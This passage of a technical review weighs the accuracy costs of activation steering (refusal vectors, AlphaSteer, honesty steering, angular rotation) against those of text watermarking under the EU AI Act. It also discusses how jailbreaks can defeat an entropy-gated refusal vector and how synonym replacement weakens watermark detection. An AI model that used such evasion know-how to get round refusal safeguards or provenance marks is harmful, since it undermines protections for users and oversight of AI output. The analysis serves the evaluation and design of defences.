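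When Raj steered Llama 3.1 8B away from refusal, the model was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts. Steering it toward hallucination had the same effect on 5. The table leaves out these prompts, so its scores make the output look better than it was. A program that needs the closing brace can't use an answer that doesn't end.

Comparing steering vectors with each other doesn't replace these tests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, for 67 behaviours in three models. Side effects were widespread, and the similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the effect. Raj found a similarly weak link, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between two vectors' similarity and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* offers a method for ranking side effects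 before deployment, but it covers changes in behaviour, not task accuracy.

### Steering only harmful prompts

If steering ordinary text causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to steer only when needed. Conditional steering compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful prompts and adds the vector only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This takes little compute, but its results depend heavily on the threshold.

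Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a matrix. Instead of a fixed vector, their method adds one that depends on the activations h themselves:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Here λ sets the strength. The matrix Δ should turn the activations of an ordinary prompt into roughly zero and those of a harmful prompt into r, the usual refusal vector. Sheng and colleagues build it as follows:

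1. They record the activations at the last token of many benign prompts and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. The requirement is that ΔH_b = 0.
2. They look for directions that the benign activations don't use, by computing the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ. If an eigenvector u has an eigenvalue of zero, then ‖H_bᵀu‖² = uᵀH_bH_bᵀu = 0, so every benign activation is perpendicular to u. These directions make up the null space.
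3. They collect these eigenvectors in a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P keeps only the part that lies in the null space, so PH_b = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = MP then satisfies the requirement, whatever M is.
4. They choose M so that harmful prompts produce the refusal vector. With the activations of harmful prompts in H_m, and copies of r in R, they minimise

$$\lVert MPH_m - R\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert MP\rVert^2,$$

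where β discourages large values. This is a standard least-squares problem, with the solution

$$M = RH_m^{\top}P^{\top}\left(PH_mH_m^{\top}P^{\top} + \beta PP^{\top}\right)^{+},$$

where the plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that exists for every matrix.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, and the second is 0 for every benign prompt and 1 for every harmful one. P then keeps only the second number, and without the penalty the method adds the refusal vector r multiplied by that number. It adds nothing for a benign prompt at (5, 0), all of r for a harmful one at (5, 1), and a tenth of r for a doubtful one at (5, 0.1).

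Activations from real benign prompts have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. Ordinary prompts therefore get a small push instead of none. The constraint covers only activations like those in the benign sample. If that sample contains no code, the method may push hard on code. The sampled activations also come from the ends of prompts, so the method has no formal guarantee for tokens in the middle of a program.

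The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. CAST is a conditional steering method that Sheng and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 65 | 0 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79 | 0 | 0 | 79 |

On the harder MATH500 problems, AlphaSteer scored within 2 points of the unsteered models. It also stopped 92% to 98% of jailbreak attempts on average, compared with 21% to 48% without steering. Limiting where the vector acts seems to work better than refining the vector. Two methods that refine the refusal vector but still add it to every prompt scored only 66% and 78% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per test, too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

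Sheng and colleagues attribute CAST's scores of zero to its rule for when to steer, which apparently classified the mathematics problems as malicious. A deployer would notice such a complete failure immediately and could adjust the rule's threshold, whereas Sheng and colleagues, who developed a rival method, had little reason to tune CAST well. The result is better evidence that deployers need to test such a rule on their own tasks than that conditional steering can't work.

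The scores of 0 and 1 for the plain refusal vector may reflect mass refusal, or the model may have been writing nonsense. Under that vector, Qwen2.5 7B still complied with 72% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark, but solved only 1% of the mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4% and solved 65%. Reading some of the failed answers would help a deployer choose a remedy, because adding benign examples may fix needless refusals, while broken text calls for a weaker vector or a different layer.

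### Steering only some tokens

A system can also decide token by token whether to steer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep a model honest when its instructions told it to deceive. They wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each one both honestly and dishonestly. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate the activations for honest answers from those for dishonest ones, which gave them an honesty direction and a boundary m along it.

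For each token, the program computes ρ, the position of its activations along that direction. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering:

- **Fixed vector.** The program adds the same vector to every token.
- **Projection to a target.** If ρ is below m, the program moves the token to a set point, μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for honest answers. Other tokens stay as they are.
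- **Mirror projection.** If ρ is below m, the program adds 2α(m − ρ), so a token just below the boundary hardly moves. At α = 1 this reflects the token across the boundary.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each method at the setting that Herbster and colleagues chose. Llama was instructed to deceive, and a language model scored its honesty from 0 to 100.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU accuracy |
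|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69 |
| Projection to a target | 77 | 65.8 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 78.9 |

Projection to a target lost 16 points on MMLU, more than the fixed vector, even though it left some tokens unchanged. Herbster and colleagues found that in this model, the classifier put much neutral text, such as MMLU questions, on the dishonest side of its boundary. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest accounts of mistakes, but it places every other kind of text on one side or the other.

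The size of the push made this worse, because the chosen α of 36 put the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. If the boundary is at 0 and honest answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the target is 4.6. A neutral token at −0.1 then moves by 4.7, while one at 0.1 doesn't move. Mirror projection, with its chosen α of 4, moves the token at −0.1 by only 0.8.

The mirror method's advantage comes partly from weaker steering, since it restored less honesty. But it is still a real improvement over the fixed vector. It scored 75.5% on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, close to the fixed vector's 77.1% and well above the unsteered model's 53.6%. It lost 3 points on MMLU, while the fixed vector lost 13.

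The large loss didn't appear on Qwen3.6-27B, where projection to a target stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered MMLU score under honesty steering. The loss was also smaller, at 4 points, when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward compassion. The position of neutral text relative to the boundary differs between models and behaviours. A deployer can check it before steering by running the unsteered model once over ordinary tasks and counting the tokens that fall below the boundary.

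Herbster and colleagues chose settings that maximised the desired behaviour while keeping at least 90% of the original coherence score. They set no limit on lost accuracy. When they steered by projection to a target, a judge gave the honesty answers 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with honest instructions. That modest drop was a poor indicator of the loss in accuracy, which was 16 points on MMLU.

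Steering only the response leaves the prompt unsteered, but it also removed most of the benefit. With projection to a target, honesty fell from 77 to 42, probably because the model had already processed the instruction to deceive before steering began.

### Rotating activations

Adding a vector changes the length of an activation as well as its direction. Many current models rescale activations before each processing step, which makes direction more important than length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, therefore rotate the activations. They pick a plane that contains the refusal direction, b₁, and a second direction, b₂, perpendicular to it. If h_P is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, steering to an angle θ gives

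$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2).$$

Rotating an activation within a plane changes only h_P, the part that lies in the plane, and preserves that part's length, so the activation can't move by more than twice the length of h_P. If an activation has a length of 100 and h_P has a length of 5, even a half-turn moves the activation by only 10. This protects a closing bracket if its activations have little to do with refusal. An adaptive version rotates only activations that point toward refusal.

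Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10-degree intervals around a full circle. They used shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with 100 questions each. Most scores stayed close to the unsteered model's or rose slightly. But with 100 questions per benchmark, a change of several points could be due to chance.

The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy on all the benchmarks at angles between about 160 and 280 degrees. On GSM8K, it often reached the right number but didn't write it in the expected format, so it scored much lower under strict marking than under a rule that accepts the last number in the answer. In a data pipeline, the same fault would leave the next program unable to parse the output.

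Without the adaptive condition, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, sometimes with refusal phrases in other languages. Larger models stayed coherent at every rotation angle. Vu and Nguyen suggest that small models pack more features into the same directions, so a rotation meant for one feature disturbs others.

### Why some studies find small losses

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) conclude that CAA leaves general capability virtually unchanged. They steered six models with three behaviour vectors, at multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The table gives the MMLU results.

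| Model | Unsteered | Range over six steered settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 |

These figures are less reassuring than the conclusion. Llama 2 lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in every setting, and the largest Qwen model always lost more than 1 point. Gemma scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so its unchanged score doesn't show that steering is harmless. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B did far worse than the 3-billion-parameter version, and steering raised the 7B model's score by up to 12.3 points. That increase probably came from a fault in how the test read the model's answers rather than a gain in knowledge.

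The TriviaQA results are also odd because accuracy on all four Qwen models stayed the same to a tenth of a point in all six settings. A vector strong enough to change MMLU scores should have altered at least a few answers, so it may not have been active in those runs.

Steering strength explains much of the real difference that remains between studies. Sheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to every prompt, which stopped nearly all jailbreaks on all three models. Raj used settings that had already passed a capability test, and they changed the probability of an answer by about 12 points. Herbster and colleagues had to steer strongly enough to override an explicit instruction to lie. We can't tell from the coefficients which study steered harder, because each uses vectors of a different length. Reporting η would make the comparison easier.

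The choice of layer also matters, because the best layer for changing behaviour may be close to layers where steering damages the text. With a fixed compassion vector, Herbster and colleagues got the best results at layer 29 of 80, but at high coefficients, steering beyond layer 30 made the text much less coherent. The best layers also differ between models. They are 29% to 40% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B and about halfway through Qwen3.6-27B.

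The choice of benchmark explains much of the remaining difference in accuracy loss, since most of the small losses were measured on multiple-choice tests. Raj's GSM8K results show that such tests can't establish that steering is safe for code.

### Code, fixed formats and entropy gating

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) tested steered models on code, though its aim was variety, not safety. It steered two small models at each layer, using a tenth of each dataset, and ranked the layers by whether the generated code had correct syntax, ran and passed its checks. For Gemma 1.1 2B, layer 3 ranked second for syntax and layer 4 ranked fourteenth, so neighbouring layers can differ greatly in how safe they are to steer when generating code. The ranks don't show how many programs steering broke at either layer.

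A deployer could steer only where the model's next-token entropy is high, just as SWEET watermarks only high-entropy tokens, and leave the activations unchanged where the model is nearly certain of the next token. In the earlier example, the right token would keep its probability of 0.99. The program would first have to run the unsteered model to find the entropy, then rerun the layers above the steering point whenever the entropy was high enough to steer.

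An entropy gate has a more serious flaw when the steering is meant to make the model refuse. A successful jailbreak can make the model almost certain of a compliant opening such as "Sure", and the gate would then turn the steering off where it was needed. The gate is therefore better suited to traits that show in word choice, such as warmth or flattery, than to refusal.

For structured output, a parser is better than entropy for deciding which tokens to steer, since it can exempt fields from steering as it does from a watermark. Steering can still affect the exempt fields, because the model has the steered text in its context when it fills them in. Putting these fields before the free text avoids this if the program leaves the prompt unsteered, but then the model can't reason before it answers.

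Even when a schema doesn't allow a refusal, a refusal vector shifts the odds between the values the schema does allow, such as `approved` and `rejected`. A program should therefore decide whether to refuse before it starts the record, and fill in the record without the refusal vector.

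## Deciding where to deploy a costly intervention

Whether an intervention is worth a loss of accuracy depends on what the deployer gains. A ban list or a refusal vector should reduce harmful answers. A watermark only helps someone identify machine-written text later, but in the European Union it is also one way to comply with the law. The law does not cover most of the tasks where a watermark does the most damage, and at least one large provider marks far more than the law requires.

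### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make sure that people can detect it as AI-generated. This duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

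The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) puts the number of signatories at about 190. They have to mark generated text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) and forbid users to remove the mark, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an explainer from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

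The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), numbered C(2026) 5054, explain which outputs need a mark. They are not binding. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines place these outputs outside Article 50(2):

- source code, meaning text in a programming, markup, query or configuration language that a computer will run or process, along with comments that are an integral part of it
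- short outputs, such as single words, captions and labels
- output that goes from one machine to another without any person seeing it
- working material inside closed industrial or product-development workflows, though not the final product

The Commission also doesn't require marking for an agent's intermediate reasoning, output that only reproduces existing content, or internal systems that extract and structure data without summarising it. Summaries do need a mark, but grammar correction, translation and transcription don't, because they don't substantially change what the user supplied.

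Code, exact quotation and data extraction therefore mostly fall outside the duty to mark output, but factual prose does not. A 300-word answer about a medicine needs a mark, although a wrong token in the dosage can do as much harm as a wrong token in a program.

Whether JSON is excluded depends on how it is used. The guidelines list JSON configuration next to SQL and YAML, and a record that one program sends to another is machine-to-machine output. But if an app shows a user a summary from a JSON field, the summary is ordinary text and probably needs a mark. The law firm William Fry reads the rule for code similarly. It expects the exclusion to cover comments and docstrings (descriptions embedded in the code), but not separate documentation or explanations from the same system, and it warns providers not to assume a blanket exemption.

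### The Commission's reasons

The Commission excludes source code because of the law's purpose in requiring marks, which is to help people recognise AI-generated content and so protect them from deception and manipulation. Content that people don't perceive, or aren't expected to interpret or act on, has little to do with that aim. The Commission doesn't argue that watermarks break programs or that detectors fail on code.

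A provider only has to do what is technically feasible, taking into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost of implementation and the state of the art. In narrow cases, the Commission accepts a lighter solution because a stronger one would cost too much for what it adds. For example, easily removed metadata is enough for a car navigation system if the output can't leave the product, and strictly technical output may need no mark at all if only a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see it. It is unclear whether lost accuracy counts as a cost of implementation. A provider could reasonably argue that it does, but would be relying on its own reading of the Act.

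The exclusions follow the law's purpose, so they are a poor guide to which outputs are fragile. The guidelines exempt a long comment in a program but not a dosage in a patient leaflet, whereas an exclusion based on damage would exempt the dosage and not the comment.

A study that the European Commission (2026) released in May found that marking methods don't significantly lower text quality, and recommended watermarks in the text itself plus metadata in structured formats. Metadata suits constrained tasks well because it doesn't change any tokens. But the Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no watermarking method yet met all four criteria.

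### What providers mark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament watermark that Google uses in Gemini. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now applies to all text from supported models worldwide, including text from the API and the coding tool Claude Code. This is more than the EU AI Act requires. The Act exempts proofreading, but Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a model-level watermark marks a corrected comma as well as a full draft. Claude's translations also carry the mark.

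Anthropic reports that its internal tests found the watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It says code carries less of the watermark than most other text, mainly in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. It also says it doesn't apply the watermark where only one token would be right, as after "2 + 2 =".

That holds when the model is nearly certain, but the sampler has no information about which answer is correct. When the model is less sure about a true-or-false field, the provider's single key could still favour the wrong value in record after record, as in the benefits example. Measuring field accuracy under the deployed key would reveal this, but testing creativity and readability wouldn't.

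OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) described text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". The company planned a regional rollout, marking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. In the API, the watermark is off by default, but customers anywhere can turn it on for certain models, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

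OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, gives an example from the method's first author. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over keys stays at 50%. Either kind of key lowers the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.88, whereas Gumbel sampling would use up the whole bit. A tight limit on entropy use should therefore reduce the damage an unlucky key can do.

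OpenAI also tested its model Astra with the watermark on and, according to 樊, found no practically meaningful loss on several benchmarks. These benchmarks are more relevant to constrained tasks than a readability test is, and the result fits the theory. But what counts as meaningful depends on the use, so a customer who can accept a loss of half a point needs to know the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

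For months it was unclear whether text from Gemini's API was watermarked. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a game developer asked because the guidelines let a company rely on its model provider's marking. A Google employee replied that API text had no watermark and that Google wasn't planning one, but later corrected this and said the text was watermarked. When others asked which models this covered and since when, the last reply was only that Google applies SynthID across several types of output and doesn't publish activation dates for each model. Search Engine Journal reports that Google describes the text watermark as a feature of the Gemini app and website, but this doesn't establish whether API text is watermarked.

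One developer in the thread asked whether JSON output changes anything, and nobody from Google answered. Developers can't check for themselves, because Google offers no public tool for detecting the watermark in text from its API.

| Service | Watermark by default | Code and JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, all products | Yes, worldwide | Marked wherever the model has a choice of tokens |
| ChatGPT and Codex | In the EU, for eligible text | Unclear, because OpenAI hasn't stated what is eligible |
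| OpenAI API | No, customers opt in | Unmarked unless the customer opts in |
| Gemini API | Yes, according to Google's correction | No answer from Google |

The entry on JSON for Claude is an inference from Anthropic's policy, which covers all generated text and lists no exception for structured output. For Codex, the headline of Bonk (2026), *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, mentions code, but OpenAI's own wording is "text" from Codex. Rijo found no eligibility criteria in OpenAI's documents. Codex writes explanations as well as programs, so the watermark could be limited to those.

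SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*, the documentation for the Grok models, describes a watermark that a customer's administrator can turn off. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a form of Gumbel sampling that draws on several hidden sets of keys. This should keep answers varied and stop one unlucky key from affecting every user. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times stricter than the 1% in most studies.

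These differences affect how easily a customer can measure the damage. Anyone using OpenAI's API can run the same prompts with the watermark on and off, but Anthropic lists no such switch. Some older Claude models may lose the watermark at unusual temperature or top-p settings, but changing those settings also changes the answers, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the watermark's effect.

### Does marking make writing worse?

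Many users objected when Anthropic announced its watermark. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who finds it unacceptable for a writing tool to sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. Some critics go further and argue that any influence on word choice makes text worse by definition.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters therefore set the threshold at 200 tokens after discussions with major providers. Bontcheva's co-chair, the computer scientist Dino Pedreschi, agrees, and the Commission also rejects the claim that its rules make AI writing worse.

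The argument from definition fails for distribution-preserving watermarks, because they make no word more likely on average. It is much stronger against green-list watermarks. Some early coverage described Claude's watermark as a green-list watermark, before Anthropic named its method.

Bontcheva's reply is only partly right. Length mainly determines how well the detector works. The damage at each token depends on the method, the strength and the model's uncertainty, and a longer text has more places where errors can occur. A length threshold helps indirectly, because a provider that doesn't need to detect very short passages can use a weaker watermark. But 200 tokens is short for a detector. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It catches substantially fewer passages on mathematics.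 A provider that wanted to catch nearly everything at 200 tokens would be tempted to strengthen the watermark.

Gruber's standard of not an iota of loss can't be tested, because no number of problems can rule out every loss. Ruling out a loss as small as half a point takes nearly 19,000 paired problems under the assumptions used earlier. Users can reasonably ask for a published upper limit on the loss for each type of task.

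### A decision for 1,000 functions

The published results for StarCoder on HumanEval allow a rough calculation of the harm and benefit of watermarking code. The table scales these results to 1,000 generated functions.

| Watermark | Working functions | Extra failures | Marked functions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 334 | – | – |
| Plain green list | 253 | 81 | 652 |
| SWEET | 326 | 8 | 835 |
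| EXP-edit | 336 | none | 85 |

Each detector also wrongly flags up to 50 of every 1,000 human-written functions. SWEET, the entropy-gated watermark, breaks less code than the plain green list and detects more of what the model generated. EXP-edit, which preserves the model's output distribution, breaks no code, but its detector catches very little generated code.

SWEET causes 8 extra failures for 835 detections, but it gives that many detections only if somebody runs the detector on every function. The failures affect everyone who uses the functions, whether or not anyone checks them. If people check 1% of the functions, SWEET gives about 8 detections for its 8 failures, and the plain list gives between 6 and 7 detections for its 81.

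False flags also matter more when people wrote most of the code being checked. If half of the functions a detector checks are watermarked, 94% of its flags are right. If one in ten is watermarked, 65% are right, and if one in a hundred is, only 14% are. A programmer who submits 20 functions of their own would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent, but they often aren't. InfoQ (2026) reports that data practitioners worry about false positives on boilerplate code and configuration files, where many people write the same few tokens and would trigger the same false flag.

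To weigh all this, a deployer has to put values on the outcomes. Suppose that people check a share s of the marked functions and an equal number of human ones. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = s\,(D\,b - F\,w) - L\,c$$

where D is the number of detections per 1,000 marked functions, F the number of false flags per 1,000 human ones and L the number of extra failures. The value of a detection is b, the cost of a false flag is w, and the cost of a broken function is c.

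Suppose a detection counts as +1, and a false flag or a broken function counts as −5. If people check a tenth of the functions, SWEET scores 0.1 × (835 − 250) − 40, or about +18. The plain green list scores −365, and EXP-edit scores −16 because its false flags outweigh its few detections. SWEET breaks even when people check about 7% of functions. It could be worthwhile in a school that runs every assignment through a detector, but it would only do harm at a company whose developers paste code into private projects that nobody will check.

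The figure of 8 is very uncertain, because a difference of 0.8 points on HumanEval is only about one problem out of 164. On data-science code, where SWEET caused 75 extra failures, the same values give only a small gain if people check every function, and a loss if they check fewer than about 94%. StarCoder is an old model, so a deployer should use figures for the current model and the kind of code the deployer works with. EU law doesn't require a mark on source code, so the benefit b has to come from another use, such as enforcing a course's rules.

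### Exempting, gating, weakening or marking another way

Exempting a task from the intervention prevents all damage to it. A provider can exempt requests that use a schema, text inside code blocks, or fields that hold numbers and names. It is hard to decide where the exempt part should end. If a provider exempted all code, a user could ask for an essay as a long Python string and get it unmarked. A narrower rule would exempt only the tokens that a computer executes and keep the watermark on long strings and comments. This rule wouldn't protect strings that have to be exact, such as file paths or database queries, so the provider would have to exempt those too.

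Entropy gating keeps some of the watermark signal in code, but it doesn't protect values the model is unsure about. Weakening the watermark reduces damage everywhere, and a better detector can sometimes make up for the lost signal. A deployer can also require more text before drawing a conclusion, for example by testing a whole repository instead of one function. Gating and weakening make the most sense for green-list watermarks. For prose, a correctly implemented distribution-preserving watermark is usually the better choice if one is available.

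Signed metadata doesn't change any tokens, so it can't break a program or misquote a statute. The provider computes a short digest of the finished file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. This works for files of any length, and false positives are practically impossible unless someone steals the key. C2PA, an open industry standard, attaches this kind of signed record to images and other files, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use it.

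Metadata is easily removed. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that metadata can hold more information than a watermark, but that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it. Copying a paragraph of text into an email also removes it. The Commission accepts metadata as one possible technique, but treats easily lost metadata as sufficient only in narrowly defined cases. Metadata usually can't replace a watermark in prose that people will copy and share. It suits code and data files better, since they tend to stay files, and the law doesn't require a mark on most of them.

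A provider can also log what its models write and compare suspicious text with the log. The guidelines mention logging and fingerprinting as acceptable techniques. Like metadata, a log doesn't change the output. The provider can recognise lightly edited text if it stores digests of short overlapping sequences instead of one digest of the whole text. For example, a 200-token function contains 191 sequences of ten tokens. Changing one token alters at most ten of them, so about 95% still match.

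A match in the provider's log doesn't prove that a programmer copied code from the model, because two programmers often write the same short function. Only the provider can search the log, and storing every answer raises privacy questions. The Commission expects marking and detection systems to avoid processing information about who created a text and to delete other personal data as soon as it is no longer needed for detection. A provider could store digests without names, but it would still hold a searchable trace of private conversations.

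Putting the legal and technical points together gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of output:

| Output | Mark required in the EU? | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and explanations | Yes | Distribution-preserving watermark |
| Medical or legal prose | Yes | The same, switched off for dosages, dates, names and quotations |
| Source code | No | No watermark, or signed files |
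| JSON that only programs read | No | No watermark |
| JSON with text for people | Probably, for that text | Watermark in the free-text fields only |
| Transcripts and exact copies | No | No watermark |

Turning the watermark off for individual values in medical prose should comply with the law, because the rest of the answer still carries the mark and the Commission judges the technical solution as a whole rather than each token.

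### Arguments about exemptions

Exempting code from watermarking would leave malicious programs unmarked, and people who want to avoid detection will look for such gaps. The loss is real but small, because someone who writes malware with a language model has good reason to remove the watermark, and renaming the variables already weakens SWEET considerably. Prose watermarks are fragile too. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. Such watermarks mostly catch people who don't try to hide their use of a model.

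A deployer can decide whether to watermark an output by its form, but it has to decide whether to refuse a request by the request's content, before the model starts writing. If it turned off refusal steering whenever the output was a program, it would remove the protection from requests for malware, which are among those it most needs to refuse.

Supporters of exemptions argue that people will switch off a measure that damages their work. There is some evidence of resistance, though not yet over damaged work. CREATe, a copyright research centre, describes strong objections to Claude's marking from small businesses and online communities, and a developer who released a removal tool because they disliked Anthropic's approach. They complained that the mark covers too much, including human writing that Claude had only processed. Users whose programs broke would have a better reason to object.

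When customers can switch the watermark off, a blanket policy may mark less text than a policy with exemptions. Suppose code makes up 30% of a provider's output. Exempting it leaves 70% marked. If a watermark on everything led customers with 40% of the output to turn it off, only 60% would be marked, and much of the unmarked text would be prose, where the watermark does little harm. These percentages are invented, but a provider that offers an opt-out could measure the real ones. A separate switch for code and structured data would let customers protect their programs while keeping the watermark on their other text.

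Broken output can also be a safety problem. Changing `<` to `<=` in an access check might admit someone who should be locked out, and a wrong digit in a dosage could injure a patient. A deployer that counts only the harm a safeguard prevents will overestimate its value. The estimate should also include the harm the safeguard causes, with the most weight on errors that tests and format checks don't catch. If a company's tests catch nine out of ten broken functions, the plain green list still adds about eight hidden faults per 1,000 functions, and SWEET adds about one.

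Being constrained is not enough reason to exempt a task. If a distribution-preserving watermark shows no loss on code under the key in use, the provider gains little by switching it off for code, and one rule for all output is easier to maintain. Anthropic can defend its blanket policy on these grounds, provided its tests include code and structured data.

### An unmarked control group

Tests before launch can't cover everything users will ask for, and a model update can change how much damage a watermark does. A provider can keep measuring after launch by leaving the intervention off for a small random share of requests and comparing the outcomes. Google split Gemini traffic this way to test SynthID-Text. A provider could keep such a control group for as long as the intervention is in use.

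Random assignment makes the comparison fair. A rise in error rates in the month after launch could come from a new model, harder questions or a software fault. These affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference between the groups points to the watermark.

The provider should measure signs of wrong output, such as programs that don't compile, tests that fail, records that don't fit their schema and users who repeat a request. Ratings are not sensitive enough for this. The provider should also report results for code, structured data and prose separately.

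A small control group is enough if there is plenty of traffic. For failure rates of p_c in the control group and p_m in the marked group, with k marked requests for every unmarked one, the control group needs about

$$n_c = \frac{7.84}{d^2}\left(p_c(1-p_c) + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{k}\right)$$

requests to have an 80% chance of revealing a difference d = p_m − p_c at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of unmarked programs fail and the watermark raises this to 5.5%, a provider that leaves 5% of requests unmarked needs about 16,000 of them, alongside 300,000 marked ones. A large coding service would reach that quickly, while a hospital might need years and should rely on paired tests instead. The formula treats requests as independent. If the provider assigns whole users instead of single requests, it needs more data, because one user's requests tend to succeed or fail together.

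The provider can test a field with fixed values without knowing the right answers. If 62% of unmarked records contain `approved` but only 55% of marked ones do, and the groups are large, the watermark is changing decisions. Dividing the marked traffic among several keys would show whether one key is causing the difference. The provider should decide in advance how large a difference calls for action, as part of its capability budget, and when it will look at the results. Testing every day and stopping at the first significant difference would produce many false alarms.

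An unmarked control group in the EU would receive prose that Article 50(2) requires the provider to mark, and the guidelines list no exception for experiments. A provider could limit the control group to code and other excluded outputs, or run it outside the EU. OpenAI's regional launch also allows a comparison with unmarked traffic elsewhere, but Europeans may ask different questions, so it would be better to compare the change in failure rates in the EU after the launch with the change in other regions over the same period. Anthropic marks its text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region, so it would have to create an unmarked group on purpose.

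A control group for refusal steering would leave some users without the safeguard. The provider can instead generate both a steered and an unsteered answer for a sample of requests, run the same checks on both and show the user only the steered one. This doubles the computation for the sample, but comparing two answers to the same request lets the provider detect a loss of quality with far fewer requests. The same method works for watermarks, and it should avoid the legal problem in the EU because the unmarked answer never reaches anyone.
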